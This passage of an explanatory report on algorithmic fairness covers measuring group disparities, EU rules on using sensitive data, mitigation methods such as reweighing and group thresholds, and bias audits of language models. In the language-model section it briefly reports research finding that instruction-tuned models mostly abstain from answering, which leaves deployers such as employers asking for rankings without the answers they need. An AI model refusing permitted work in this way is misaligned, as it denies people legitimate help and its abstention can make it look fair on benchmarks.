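| Repeat the calculation at other cutoffs | If the gap is large only near 0.5, many people in one group score just below the cutoff |
| Find which game results lower one group's scores | Whether a few features cause most of the gap |
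| Compare scores with later job performance, by group | Whether the scores underrate one group, at least among people the employer hired |

The last check matters most for deciding whether a disparity is harmful bias, because a gap could reflect a skill that the job requires. Bommasani and colleagues had no data on job performance, so they could not tell how well the games predicted it. They also could not determine whether a less discriminatory algorithm would have served the employers as well. The study therefore does not show that any employer broke the law.

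### Finding out who belongs to which group

The team cannot do any of these calculations without knowing people's race, sex or other traits. Van Bekkum (2024), in *Using sensitive data to de-bias AI systems*, adapts an example from the Netherlands, where a government agency used software to find students who claimed to live away from home in order to get a larger grant. The software used only students' type of education, age and distance from their parents' home. Any of these could be a proxy for ethnicity, and the agency could not check without knowing the students' ethnicity. Public statistics by postcode would have been a poor substitute because they describe all residents, not just the students who received grants.

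Asking people directly is the simplest method, and it lets them describe themselves. Many will decline, especially if they fear their answer will affect the decision. A team can compare the overall selection rates of people who answered and people who didn't. A large difference suggests that the results for those who answered may not apply to everyone, but a small one does not prove that they do.

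Some organizations estimate ethnicity from names or addresses instead, and errors in these estimates usually make gaps look smaller. Suppose two equally large groups have selection rates of 50% and 38%, and the method puts 80% of each group in the right category. The first category will contain 80% first-group members and 20% second-group members, so its selection rate will be 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 38% = 47.6%. The second category's rate will be 40.4%. The measured impact ratio is then 0.85 instead of 0.76, so a system that should have failed the four-fifths rule passes it.

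This calculation assumes that the mistakes are unrelated to the decisions. If employers discriminate mainly against people with recognizably Black names, a method that estimates ethnicity from names will identify those people most easily and could exaggerate the gap for the whole group. An organization can measure such errors by asking a sample of people for their ethnicity and comparing their answers with the estimates. Bommasani and colleagues did not have applicants' names and used only what people reported.

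Synthetic data, invented records that imitate the statistics of real ones, can protect privacy while a team develops its test, but it can't fully replace real group data. If nobody knows how often a system rejects people from a certain ethnic group, the invented records can only reproduce someone's assumption about that rate.

A trusted third party, such as a statistics office, could hold the traits separately. The company would send its decisions with coded identities, and the third party would return only the selection rate for each group. The company would never see anyone's ethnicity. The third party would need a lawful reason to hold the data, and small groups would still be a risk. If a group has three members and a selection rate of zero, the company knows that all three were rejected.

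### Article 4a of the EU AI Act

In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) generally forbids organizations from using "special categories" of personal data. Van Bekkum notes that these include four of the six traits protected by EU discrimination directives: ethnicity, religion, disability and sexual orientation. The other two, age and sex, are not special categories, so a team can use them under the ordinary data protection rules. People can explicitly consent to the use of special category data, but in many situations their consent is not legally valid.

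The AI Act originally made an exception for providers of high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) moved this exception to a new Article 4a and extended it to deployers of high-risk systems, and to providers and deployers of all other AI systems and models. Lawmakers reasoned that bias can also come from how a deployer uses a system, and that systems outside the high-risk category can also do harm, such as software that scores applications for public permits. They intended the exception to apply from 2 August 2026, so that providers could start testing before their duties for high-risk systems take effect.

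Under Article 4a, an organization may process special categories of data only as far as strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. For the newly added organizations, the bias must also be likely to affect health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination. All of them have to meet six conditions:

- Other data, including synthetic or anonymized data, would not do the job.
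- The organization limits reuse of the data and protects them with up-to-date security, including pseudonyms in place of names.
- Only authorized people have access, under a duty of confidentiality, and the organization documents that access.
- No other party receives the data or gets access to them.
- The organization deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
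- Its records explain why it needed the data and why other data would not have been enough.

The European Data Protection Supervisor and the European Data Protection Board issued a joint opinion on the proposal on 20 January 2026. Under the final text, everyone who may now use the exception must meet its original conditions.

Some of these conditions make good testing harder. The ban on access by other parties seems to prevent a company from giving the data to outside researchers, which is how the disparities at pymetrics became known. A third party could collect the traits itself and return only totals, which might avoid the problem but would need its own legal basis. The deletion rule may leave a company that retrains its model every month without the data to test each new version.

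Article 4a also does not require the newly added organizations to test for bias, and it does not provide the data needed to do so. To test for ethnic bias, a company that never recorded its applicants' ethnicity still has to ask them, and they can refuse.

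## Reducing a disparity once it is found

A team that has confirmed a disparity can change the data, the training or the decisions, and free software includes ready-made corrections for all three. The team should first find out what caused the disparity, because these corrections can only work with the information the model already has. If the developers of the health-cost algorithm had made it select equal shares of Black and White patients, it would still have ranked the patients in each group by cost instead of illness.

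### Matching the remedy to the cause

*FairSelect* (Souligne, Mixton-Garcia and Subbian, 2026) pairs twelve corrections with the kind of bias each one addresses. The last column of this table draws on that list, which includes no correction for a badly chosen target.

| Cause of the gap | What to try first | Correction that addresses it |
|---|---|---|
| The target is a poor stand-in for the aim | A different target | None |
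| Labels are slanted against a group | New labels from an independent source | Relabeling borderline cases |
| A group has too few examples | More data from that group | Artificial examples that blend real ones |
| The same facts predict different outcomes in different groups | Facts that explain the difference | A separate model for each group |
| The records link group membership to the outcome | Finding out how the link arose | Reweighing the examples |

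A team can also limit what the model decides. A lender whose model wrongly refuses many creditworthy people in one group could let it approve loans but have a loan officer review every application it would refuse. This takes staff time, and it helps only if the officers judge those applicants better than the model does.

### Before training: reweighing

Reweighing makes some past examples count for more than others in training. Each example gets the weight

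P(group) × P(outcome) / P(group, outcome)

The weight is the share of records that would have this group and outcome if the two were unrelated, divided by the actual share. In the loan table, half the applicants belong to group A and 40% of all applicants would repay, so repayers from A would make up 20% of the records if group and repayment were unrelated. Their actual share is 25%, so their weight is 0.20/0.25 = 0.8.

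| | Number | Weight | Weighted number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A, would repay | 500 | 0.8 | 400 |
| Group A, would default | 500 | 1.2 | 600 |
| Group B, would repay | 300 | 1.33 | 400 |
| Group B, would default | 700 | 0.86 | 600 |

In the weighted data, 40% of each group repays. A postcode that reveals only someone's group no longer helps to predict repayment, so the model is unlikely to learn to use it. But if the groups really do repay at different rates, the model will tend to overestimate repayment in B and underestimate it in A.

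The weights change the training data but not the actual applicants. A model that approves 80% of people who would repay and 20% of those who would default, regardless of group, approves 44% of each group in the weighted data, but 50% of A and 38% of B among real applicants. Reweighing therefore does not guarantee anything about the final gap, and the team has to measure it again.

Reweighing often helps in practice. *Software Fairness Dilemma* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports 32 tests of it on data about income, credit, reoffending, bank customers and health care. On average, the selection rate of the advantaged groups fell from 48.9% to 44.6% and that of the disadvantaged groups rose from 34.8% to 38.5%, which cut the gap from 14 percentage points to 6.

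### During training: a penalty on the disparity

Developers can instead change what training tries to minimize, from the error alone to

error + λ × gap between groups

where λ sets how much a gap costs. One widely used version, the reductions method, works by repeated retraining:

1. Train an ordinary model, in which every mistake costs the same.
2. Measure the gap between groups.
3. Raise the cost of decisions that widen the gap, and lower the cost of those that narrow it.
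4. Retrain with the new costs, and repeat until the gap is within the limit the team has set.
5. Keep a mixture of the resulting models, and pick one at random for each decision.

A short calculation shows what the penalty does to an applicant. Suppose there are n people in each group and the gap is A's selection rate minus B's. Take an applicant who has a chance p of repaying and, judging by the recorded facts, a chance a of belonging to group A. Approving this person adds 2p − 1 expected correct decisions out of 2n, and changes the gap by (2a − 1)/n on average. Approval is worthwhile if (2p − 1)/2n is greater than λ(2a − 1)/n, which simplifies to

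p > 0.5 + λ(2a − 1)

With λ = 0.1, an applicant whose facts clearly mark them as a member of A needs a 60% chance of repaying, while one whose facts mark them as a member of B needs 40%. An applicant from a postcode where 80% of applicants belong to A needs 56%. The lender never has to ask applicants their group at decision time, because the model uses proxies such as postcode instead. A member of B who lives in that postcode therefore also needs 56%.

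Other methods in this family have the same aim. In adversarial training, for example, a second model is trained to predict each person's group from the main model's predictions, and the main model is penalized whenever the second model is right, as *Procedural Fairness via Group Counterfactual Explanation* (2026) explains.

### After training: a threshold for each group

The third family changes how the organization uses the model's scores without changing the model. The team calculates each group's selection rate and error rates at every possible threshold, using people with known outcomes who were not in the training data. It then picks the combination of thresholds that satisfies its fairness measure and whose errors do the least harm. From then on, it looks up each applicant's group and applies that group's threshold.

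*Fairness in Risk Assessment Instruments* (2020) recommends post-processing for proprietary tools, such as those courts buy, because it requires only the tool's output and the person's group. Often no single threshold per group gives equal true and false positive rates across groups, so the software switches between two thresholds at random. Chance can then decide the outcome for an applicant whose score falls between them. In *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026), Narla got different decisions from identical runs of a popular fairness tool until fixing its random seed.

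### Choosing between the three

| | Reweighing | Penalty in training | Threshold per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the team must control | The data and retraining | The training procedure | Only how it uses the scores |
| Group needed at decision time | No | Usually not | Yes |
| Accuracy cost | Hard to predict | Adjustable through the penalty | Depends on how well the scores rank people |
| Legal exposure in US lending and hiring | Lower | Lower | Highest |

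Ferrara expects a fairness penalty during training to give the best balance of accuracy and fairness, because training weighs the two together. *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness* (2023) contradicts this with stronger evidence. It compared 1,000 models after resetting all their thresholds, so that none kept the benefit or burden of a fairness constraint. On US income data, adjusting the thresholds of the most accurate unconstrained model worked as well as or better than training a model with a constraint. A hospital that may lawfully use a patient's group might therefore need only to adjust its model's thresholds.

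Setting different thresholds for different groups carries legal risk for US lenders and employers. Suppose a lender's threshold is 0.6 for group A and 0.4 for group B. An applicant from A who scores 0.5 is refused, but a member of B with the same score would be approved. This is disparate treatment because the applicant's group determined the outcome, and wanting to reduce a disparity is not automatically a defense. Title VII explicitly forbids employers from using different cutoff scores on employment tests because of race, color, religion, sex or national origin.

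Reweighing and penalties are easier to defend because the finished model can treat people with the same recorded facts the same way. But both methods still use group membership in training to change who gets approved, so a lawyer should review them too.

### How well the corrections work

In *Bias Begins with Data*, Simson, Fabris and colleagues (2025) tested seven methods from all three families on 44 datasets. Counting the different protected traits in each dataset gave 136 test cases, and repeating each with five random splits gave 5,440 models. They measured gaps in selection rates and error rates on a scale from 0 to 1. Many of the changes in these gaps were 0.01 or less, and the larger gains in fairness often came with lower accuracy. No method was consistently best, and one that ranked well overall sometimes failed to produce a usable model.

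Chen and colleagues got more encouraging results from eight methods, including several recent ones. Across 256 combinations of method and task, the disadvantaged group's selection rate rose significantly in 64% and fell in 3%. The group's false positive rate also rose in 61%, so some of the newly selected people did not have the predicted outcome. In lending, these would be borrowers who default.

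Group-specific thresholds seem to work better when the original gap is large. Narla tested them on eight tasks, two of which shared a dataset, with two or three kinds of model for each. The thresholds narrowed the gap in 9 of the 14 cases where selection rates had differed by more than 20 percentage points, but widened it in 3 of the 4 where they had differed by less than 5 points. Four cases are weak evidence, and a tiny gap has more room to grow than to shrink, but applying the thresholds to a system that is already nearly even still seems unwise.

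Small groups and reused training data explained the five failures among the large gaps. Four disappeared when Narla ignored groups with fewer than 30 people in the test data, one of which had a single member. In the fifth, a model of students' grades, the gap grew from 23.5 to 36.3 points when Narla chose the thresholds on the same records used to train the model. Choosing them on separate records reduced the gap to 0.7 points.

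*Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs* (Tan, Hu and Zhang, 2026) found that, on images, most corrections did not reliably beat an ordinary model with carefully tuned training settings. Some published methods may therefore have looked successful largely because they were compared with badly tuned models. The most dependable improvement came from data augmentation, which randomly distorts the training pictures and was not invented for fairness. It raised overall performance on all seven datasets and left neither group worse off on any of them, but on five the gap between the groups widened slightly. Whether that counts as a success depends on whether the aim is to narrow the gap or to improve results for the group that had the worse ones.

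### Corrections that fail in new places or for other groups

Souligne and colleagues trained models to predict strokes, using data from 8,777 patients with an irregular heartbeat in six US states. They then tested the models on 2,383 patients from five other states in later years. Black patients made up 9% of the first group and 28% of the second, and strokes were twice as common in the second.

Only 22.3% of the runs with a single correction narrowed the gap in error rates between groups defined by race and sex. On average, these corrections widened the gap by 0.072 on a scale from 0 to 1. Combining corrections did no better on average, although the best combination cut one model's gap from 0.063 to 0.014 with almost no change in accuracy. That result probably overstates the improvement, since it was the best of many results on a test set with only about 350 strokes.

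The corrections failed on a new population of patients, although they had generally worked on artificial datasets in which the researchers had planted one known flaw each. Souligne and colleagues do not report how the corrections performed on patients like those in the training data, so the new population may explain only part of the failure. Amsterdam had a similar problem when its reweighted model for screening welfare applications showed new disparities in a live trial.

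A correction can also create a gap on a trait that nobody checked. Suppose group B in the loan example is half women, and the model approves 190 men and 190 women. The lender lowers B's threshold to approve 120 more people, all of them men who had scored just below the old threshold. B's selection rate now matches A's 50%, but within B the lender approves 62% of men and 38% of women. Chen and colleagues cite earlier research in which reducing bias on one trait increased it on others. In their own tests with two traits at once, the least favored of four groups usually gained, while the second most favored lost about as often as it gained.

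Many developers are poorly prepared to catch such problems. Das, Uddin and colleagues (2025), in *Applications and Challenges of Fairness APIs in Machine Learning Software*, studied 204 public software projects that used fairness libraries and 4,212 posts about problems with the libraries. People reported bugs and installation trouble, and also asked what fairness meant in their setting, which method to use and how to tell whether a correction had worked. Most projects measured gaps between whole groups but neglected subgroups. Some projects were only learning exercises, so companies may do better, but a team should not assume that a library will choose the method or check the result.

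### Leveling down

The lender in the loan example could equalize selection rates by cutting group A's approvals from 500 to 380. This would bring the impact ratio to 1.0 without giving any more people in group B a loan. If the cuts fell evenly on the people approved, 96 of the 120 who lost their loans would have repaid. Philosophers call this leveling down and use it as an objection to valuing equality for its own sake, because it is hard to see what is good about a change that hurts some people and helps nobody.

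In one of Narla's tests, a model flagged the poorest quarter of borrowers as likely defaulters 2.8 times as often as the richest quarter. Group-specific thresholds brought the ratio to 0.97, but the share of borrowers flagged in each quarter rose from under 4% to about 40%, when only 20% of borrowers defaulted. Part of the increase came from a setting that made the software give more weight to missed defaulters, and Narla did not measure how large that part was.

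In one of Tan and colleagues' experiments, on images of skin lesions, a penalty during training narrowed the gap in AUC between younger and older patients from 0.041 to 0.031, but the AUC for the worse-served age group fell from 0.847 to 0.826.

Under a 2022 settlement with the US Justice Department, Meta adjusts its bids for housing ads so that the mix of people shown an ad, by sex and estimated race, is closer to the mix of people eligible to see it. Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, ran 36 pairs of identical ads with and without the adjustment. The adjustment reduced the imbalance, but the adjusted ads reached 9.8% fewer people on average and cost 12% more per person reached. In four of six comparisons using an ad for a hair product, fewer people in both groups saw the adjusted version.

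The settlement also measures balance by how many times an ad is shown instead of how many people see it. Showing an ad once each to 100 men and 100 times to one woman therefore counts as perfectly balanced. Imana and colleagues tried a simpler method that splits the advertiser's budget, and it reached more people in every group than Meta's method did, at lower cost. The loss therefore came from Meta's design and isn't an unavoidable result of making ad delivery fairer.

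Equalized odds can make some leveling down unavoidable. Suppose that, at a false positive rate of 20%, a model can find 80% of the creditworthy people in group A but only 60% in group B. To equalize both rates at that false positive rate, the lender has to lower A's 80% to 60%, and B gains nothing. *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?* (2025) gives the same explanation for a correction that met equalized odds while every subgroup's results got worse.

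### Replies to the objection

The usual reply is to keep the goal of equality but add a minimum for each group. Tan and colleagues' "no harm" rule requires that

error of the new model in group a ≤ error of the old model in group a, for every group a

Among the models that pass, the team picks the one with the smallest gap. A related approach ignores the gap and minimizes the highest error among the groups. Either rule would have ruled out the skin-lesion correction.

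Chen and colleagues tested a version of this idea by applying the strongest of their eight methods only to the disadvantaged group and keeping the original decisions for everyone else. The disadvantaged group kept its gains and the advantaged group lost nothing. Overall selection rates rose by 3.3 percentage points, compared with 2.3 when the method was applied to everyone. But in 16 of 32 tests, the gap in selection rates between the groups was significantly larger than when the method was applied to everyone. The approach also requires extra places to give out, and it treats people differently by group at decision time, which brings back the legal problem.

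The objection often doesn't apply when places are limited. If a lender can make only 450 loans, any extra loans for B must come from A's share. Chen and colleagues found this pattern for all eight methods on tabular data (data in rows and columns). Earlier studies of images and text had more often found losses without gains. One suggested reason is that large image models fit their training data almost perfectly, so a correction that works in training doesn't carry over to new cases.

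Another defense of requiring equal error rates, from Hardt and colleagues, is that it gives a lender a reason to collect better data on B. That is plausible if better data exist and the lender can afford them. Until the data improve, though, the lender turns down more creditworthy people in A, and it might simply make fewer loans instead.

The no-harm rule also has a weakness, because it entitles each group to keep the results it got from the old model. If slanted labels had led that model to favor A, the rule would preserve the bias. A team can avoid this by basing the minimum on what people need, for instance by requiring a cancer test to find at least 90% of cases in every group.

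### Whether fairness must cost accuracy

The most accurate rule that satisfies a fairness measure can't be more accurate than the most accurate rule overall, and it may be less accurate. In the loan example, a perfect model would approve 500 people from A and 300 from B. If it had to approve both groups at the same rate, it would get at least 200 of the 2,000 decisions wrong, so its accuracy could not exceed 90%. Requiring equal true positive rates would not lower its accuracy, since it already approves everyone who would repay.

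Real models are not perfect, however. The lender's model is right about 80% of applicants, so a better one could be more accurate and still have equal selection rates. The argument also assumes that the labels are correct. *A Sandbox Tool to Bias(Stress)-Test Fairness Algorithms* (2022) describes a setting in which the training data are biased but the test data are not. In that setting, the most accurate model also comes closest to equalized odds, but a correction did not recover that model with 300 or 3,000 examples.

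In most experiments, correcting a disparity reduces accuracy somewhat. *IFFair* (2025) reports that most of the methods it compared lowered predictive performance, and that none improved it on every dataset and measure. The size of the loss varies widely. When Narla equalized predictions of who would pass the bar exam, three models each closed at least 96% of the gap between racial groups, but one lost 15.9 percentage points of accuracy while another lost 1.0. Some of that loss came from the change in how the software weighed errors, so the fairness constraint alone may have reduced accuracy less.

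Some corrections cause no measurable loss of accuracy. Samad and colleagues report that their earlier correction, made during training, reduced racial disparities in mortgage approvals by 13% without lowering accuracy. Developers can sometimes achieve a similar result without a correction by choosing among equally accurate models.

The trade-off between accuracy and reducing a disparity is therefore real when a model is already as good as its data allow and is judged against reliable labels. Few organizations know that their model meets these conditions. An organization that defends a disparity as necessary for accuracy should be able to show which other targets, data and models it tried, and how much accuracy it would have lost with each.

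## Language models: where bias enters and how it is tested

A lender's model is used for one decision about one kind of applicant, so a team can list the groups, measure the gaps between them and limit how large those gaps may be. A large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, generates text in response to whatever text it receives. The same model might rank job applicants for one customer, draft letters to tenants for another and advise a student on universities. Its provider can't know everyone it will affect or what would count as an error in each case. Most deployers rent the model and never see its training data.

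Bias is harder to measure when a model produces text rather than a decision. If a chatbot writes a warmer letter to one tenant than to another, there is no selection rate to calculate. Hiding protected traits is also harder, because a name, a club membership, a dialect or a voice can reveal them. A good test result in one use is also weak evidence that the model will be fair in another.

### Where bias enters

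Developers first train a language model to predict the next word in an enormous collection of text. The target is the word a person wrote next, a rough proxy for a fair or useful answer. If the text describes a group with contempt, the model becomes more likely to predict contemptuous words. *Generative Language Models Exhibit Social Identity Biases* (2023) tested this by training models further on tweets by US partisans, and the models reproduced the biases in the tweets.

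Text that merely reports a bias may pass it on too. Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026), in *Mimicry Without Understanding*, gave ChatGPT-4o and Qwen, a Chinese model, descriptions of people following the crowd in economic choices. The models copied the behavior even when the description made clear that it did not reflect people's actual preferences. Yechiam and Tarabeih suggest that scientific papers about biases could become self-fulfilling. Their four studies did not cover bias against social groups, so it is uncertain whether a paper documenting racial discrimination would have the same effect.

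Developers also filter the text to remove spam and abuse. In Maarten Sap's experiment, annotators often marked tweets in African American English as offensive. A filter trained on labels like these could discard too much text in that dialect. If 1% of the text is in the dialect, and the filter removes 30% of that text but only 5% of the rest, the dialect's share falls to 0.74%.

Next, people or another AI model compare pairs of answers, and developers train the model to produce the kind they prefer. Raters have the same blind spots as other annotators, and a slight leaning among them can grow. A common method gives each answer a reward r, chosen so that the odds of a rater preferring answer A to answer B are e^(r_A − r_B). Fully trained on those rewards, the model has

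new odds of A over B = old odds × e^((r_A − r_B)/β)

where β controls how closely it must stick to its earlier behavior. Suppose the model was equally likely to give either answer and raters prefer A 60% of the time, which is odds of 1.5. With β = 1, the model will choose A over B 60% of the time. With β = 0.2, the odds become 1.5⁵, or about 7.6, and the model will choose A 88% of the time. If A is a story in which the nurse is a woman, a mild preference among raters has become close to a rule.

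Using an AI model as the rater saves money, but the model may itself be biased when it judges whether other text is biased. Mothilal, Zhang and colleagues call this "second-order bias" and warn that current tests do not capture it systematically.

Developers also write rules about which answers are acceptable, sometimes taking into account government demands such as US requirements for ideological neutrality. These rules guide either the raters or the training itself. In *Bias Similarity Measurement*, Jeong, Ma and Houmansadr (2026) compared 30 models on more than a million prompts and found that instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests, mainly makes it abstain from answering. Abstaining prevents some offensive replies, but it doesn't help an employer that asks for a ranking.

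Finally, the deployer writes a prompt that sets the model's task and role. *Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026) found that telling models to act as a senior human resources expert instead of a regular recruiter widened the salary gap between men and women in some models and narrowed it in others. A provider that tests its model with one prompt therefore can't guarantee what a customer will get with another.

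### Paired résumés

The most direct way to test a language model for bias is to give it two versions of a document that differ only in a sign of group membership, such as a name. Economists have long tested employers this way, using résumés. Because the two versions are otherwise identical, the method can detect small differences in how groups are treated.

Suppose a model reads male and female versions of 1,000 résumés. It recommends both versions of 430, neither version of 460, only the male version of 70 and only the female version of 40. The selection rates are 50% and 47%. The z-test from the section on testing real systems would treat the versions as 2,000 unrelated people and give z = 1.3, which is not significant. A paired test uses only the 110 résumés on which the decisions differ:

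z = (70 − 40) / √(70 + 40) = 2.9

That is well above 1.96. Language models can also answer the same request differently each time, so the tester should send some identical résumés twice to see how often the answer changes by chance.

Keita and colleagues used 2,484 public résumés without names and made twelve versions of each, for men and women in six racial or ethnic groups. The work history, education and skills stayed the same. For every version, five models (GPT-3.5, GPT-4o mini, DeepSeek, Llama and Mistral) estimated a salary, recommended ten jobs and wrote a short rationale in each of the two roles. The average estimated salary was higher for the male versions in all ten combinations of model and role, by 0.98% to 2.82%. On a salary of $60,000, that is about $590 to $1,690 a year.

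Besides names and pronouns, the versions differed in wording, with words such as "decisive" for men and "empathetic" for women. When the researchers gave both versions of 300 résumés the same wording, the male name, title and pronouns raised the salary in three of four models acting as a regular recruiter, but in only one of four acting as a senior expert. Male-coded wording raised it in all eight cases. Where the name, title and pronouns had a detectable effect, they accounted for roughly a third to three fifths of the salary gap. A woman who used male-coded words such as "decisive" might avoid much of the remaining gap.

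The results for race were less consistent and harder to interpret. Each group's résumés also listed different memberships, so a model may have been reacting to those rather than to race. When tested, four models identified the race on almost all of the Black, Asian, Arab and Hispanic résumés but on only 8% of the White ones, mostly because they answered that they could not tell. The comparison was therefore closer to one between résumés that signaled a minority group and résumés that signaled no race.

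An audit's findings also depend on what it measures. In the role of a regular recruiter, GPT-4o mini estimated $899 more on average for the male version, and its rationales described women with warmer and less forceful adjectives. Much of the difference in adjectives came from repeating words already in the résumés. Across the models, management jobs were recommended only slightly more for men, so an audit of job lists alone would have found little difference.

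A model can treat groups unequally even when the gap between their average scores is zero. In *Evaluating LLM Behavior in Hiring*, Hoffmann, Jouffroy and colleagues (2026) used profiles from a European freelance marketplace and varied every qualification along with the group. They found minimal average discrimination against minorities, but the same qualifications carried different weight in different groups. Suppose a model scores people in group A at 50 without a degree and 60 with one, and people in group B at 53 and 57. If half of each group has a degree, both groups average 55. But with a cutoff of 58, only graduates from group A get through.

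### Dialect and accent

People often reveal their background by how they write or speak. Dalhousie News' *Could the way you write affect how AI judges you?* (2026) describes an experiment by Chowdhury Abdullah and Rita Orji, reported in their paper *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions of Large Language Models*. They adapted a 1960s technique in which listeners rate recordings of one message in different accents. Each of their 260 sets of sentences expressed the same meaning in Standard American English, African American Vernacular English, Nigerian Standard English and Nigerian Pidgin. Ten open-weight models, which anyone can download, judged the writer as a possible tenant, neighbor and roommate, producing more than half a million scores.

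The researchers did not ask for a verdict on the writer. They looked at the probability each model gave to words such as "reliable" and "shady". A simple way to score such a test is

log(P(word | dialect) / P(word | standard English))

which is zero if the dialect makes no difference. If "shady" rises from 2% to 3%, the word has become 1.5 times as likely. The models did associate the varieties with different stereotypes. The Nigerian varieties matter because earlier studies compared only the two American ones, which made it hard to separate a reaction to race from a reaction to low-prestige speech. Nigerian Standard English and Nigerian Pidgin differ in prestige, but both point to a Nigerian writer.

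In an interview with Smith (2026), *Studying covert dialect bias of large language models*, Abdullah says that ordinary testing will miss covert dialect bias because it appears in the probabilities of words rather than in the final text. This also limits what the experiment proves, since a word can become 1.5 times as likely and still never appear. *Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects* (2025) helps fill this gap by testing decisions as well as word associations. Every model showed the bias in both. Telling the model that someone spoke a dialect had a stronger effect than writing in the dialect, although earlier work had found little bias when prompts named a group openly.

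Sentences with the same meaning can differ in formality, so a model may partly be reacting to casual writing. Adding a casual version in standard English would test that. Bias can also depend on whether the model sees the texts together. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026) had models rate tweets in African American and standard English either separately or together, and the bias was stronger when they saw both. A tool that ranks applicants against each other may therefore do more harm than one that scores them one at a time.

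Dialect can also affect the quality of help people receive when the task doesn't involve judging them. *When 'I think' costs you* (Dobson, 2026) reports research in which chatbots wrote less polished workplace text when the request used phrasing more common among women.

Models that process speech can also treat people differently because of their accents. *VIBE* (2026) scored how much audio models' answers shifted with the speaker's accent in five kinds of task. In a check on 24 speakers, the score averaged 8.25 when the models gave advice but 1.97 when they reviewed job candidates, so a company that tested only candidate review would have missed most of the problem. *The Voice Behind the Words* (2026) reports that models were about equally polite to everyone, with 88% of comparisons for respectfulness ending in a tie, but less helpful to speakers with some accents. In LFM2-Audio, average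 helpfulness was 0.59 points lower for Eastern European than for Southern British accents, while the widest gap in Qwen3-Omni was 0.14. When an AI judge had to pick the best and worst answers, its choices showed no significant difference between any accent and mainstream US English, so a team that relied on that judge alone might have concluded that there was no bias to correct.

*Bias in the Ear of the Listener* (2026) found that nine models answering spoken questions were relatively robust to demographic factors, though sensitive to the language and the order of the options. Questions with fixed answers give a model less opportunity to show bias than requests for advice do. When a model also sees the speaker, the face can distort its judgment of the speech. *Visual Interference in Speech Evaluation* (2026) paired the same native-speaker audio with different faces. In English, most of the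 closed commercial models reported a foreign accent when the face was Asian.

### Association tests and question benchmarks

Psychologists measure unconscious associations by how readily people pair certain words. In a simple version for language models, researchers give the model a male name, a female name and a list of words, and ask it to attach a name to each word. If the model attaches the male name to 8 of 10 work words and 3 of 10 home words, the size of the association is the difference between those proportions, 0.5. Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations*, found that models can pass direct tests of social bias and still make stereotyped associations, much as people with egalitarian beliefs do. According to Keita and colleagues, stereotypes also appeared in a task closer to a real decision, when models that passed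 the direct tests had to compare two candidates.

Question benchmarks give a model a short scene and a multiple-choice question. For example, an old man and a young man are standing at a ticket machine, and the model is asked which of them can't work it. The scene doesn't reveal this, so the right answer is "can't tell". In other items the scene does contain the answer, which may go against the stereotype. These tests are cheap and easy to repeat, but a model that has learned to abstain does well on the first type of question whatever associations it has. Le Jeune, Duchesne and colleagues (2026) consider the well-known benchmarks saturated, meaning that recent models score too well for the tests to tell them apart. They had 23 models write more than 650,000 stories in 10 languages, and harmful stereotypes reappeared. The stereotypes varied by language, targeting groups that are prominent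 where people speak it, so an English test would miss some of them.

Test writers have to guess which stereotypes to look for. In *Bias Association Discovery Framework for Open-Ended LLM Generations*, Pan, Raj and Zhu instead extract associations from text the model writes freely, which can reveal some that nobody thought to test for. Someone still has to decide which of these associations are harmful.

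| Test | Good for | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Paired résumés | Isolating the effect of a name or other cue | Qualifications that count for more in one group |
| Dialect and accent pairs | Cues people give without meaning to | Whether style or formality caused the difference |
| Word associations | Stereotypes that direct questions don't reveal | Whether the association changes a decision |
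| Question benchmarks | Comparing many models cheaply | Bias in long answers, and models that simply abstain |
| Realistic tasks | The deployer's own use | Other uses, and rare groups |

### Why résumé audits disagree

Published audits disagree on which group benefits. In work from 2024 that Keita and colleagues review, models writing hiring emails favored White over Hispanic applicants, and another study found a preference for White female-sounding names. In 2025, a GPT model that scored about 361,000 résumés gave women higher scores and Black men lower ones. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, found that any bias favored Black over White candidates and female over male candidates, across all models and scenarios. The gap in interview rates reached 12 percentage points. For comparison, distinctively Black names lowered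 the contact rate by 2.1 percentage points in Patrick Kline's experiment on human employers.

The models are part of the explanation. Some recent models show less bias when a prompt states race or sex directly. Developers may also have trained some models so hard against discrimination that they are now biased in the opposite direction. That would fit the results of Karvonen and Marks, but an audit of outputs cannot confirm it. The 2026 audit by Keita and colleagues found higher salaries for men, so newer audits do not always show results more favorable to women. That audit included models as old as GPT-3.5, so a paper's date is a poor guide to the age of the models it tested.

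Studies also test models on different tasks. A model could invite more women to interviews but suggest lower salaries for them, so an audit of interviews and an audit of salaries could reach opposite conclusions and both be right. In the study of hiring emails, acceptance rates shifted across 820 wordings of the prompt. A name can suggest income, education or nationality as well as race, and two lists of "Black names" may differ in these respects.

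Karvonen and Marks found that simple instructions against bias, which had worked in controlled tests, failed once the prompt included the kind of realistic detail an employer would give. Telling a model to be selective can also make a small bias look larger. Suppose two groups' scores follow the same bell curve, except that the model scores one group a fifth of a standard deviation lower. If the cutoff admits half of the favored group, it admits 42% of the other, for an impact ratio of 0.84, which passes the four-fifths rule. If it admits only the top 10% of the favored group, it admits 6.9% of the other, and the ratio falls to 0.69, which fails.

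If a model gives qualifications different weight in different groups, moving the cutoff can reverse which group is favored. In the earlier example with degrees, a cutoff of 58 admits only group A's graduates, while a cutoff of 52 admits everyone in group B and only half of group A. No single study can settle which group "AI" favors. An employer needs an audit of the model version it uses, with its own prompt and job descriptions, and should repeat the audit when any of these changes.

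### Preferences among invented groups

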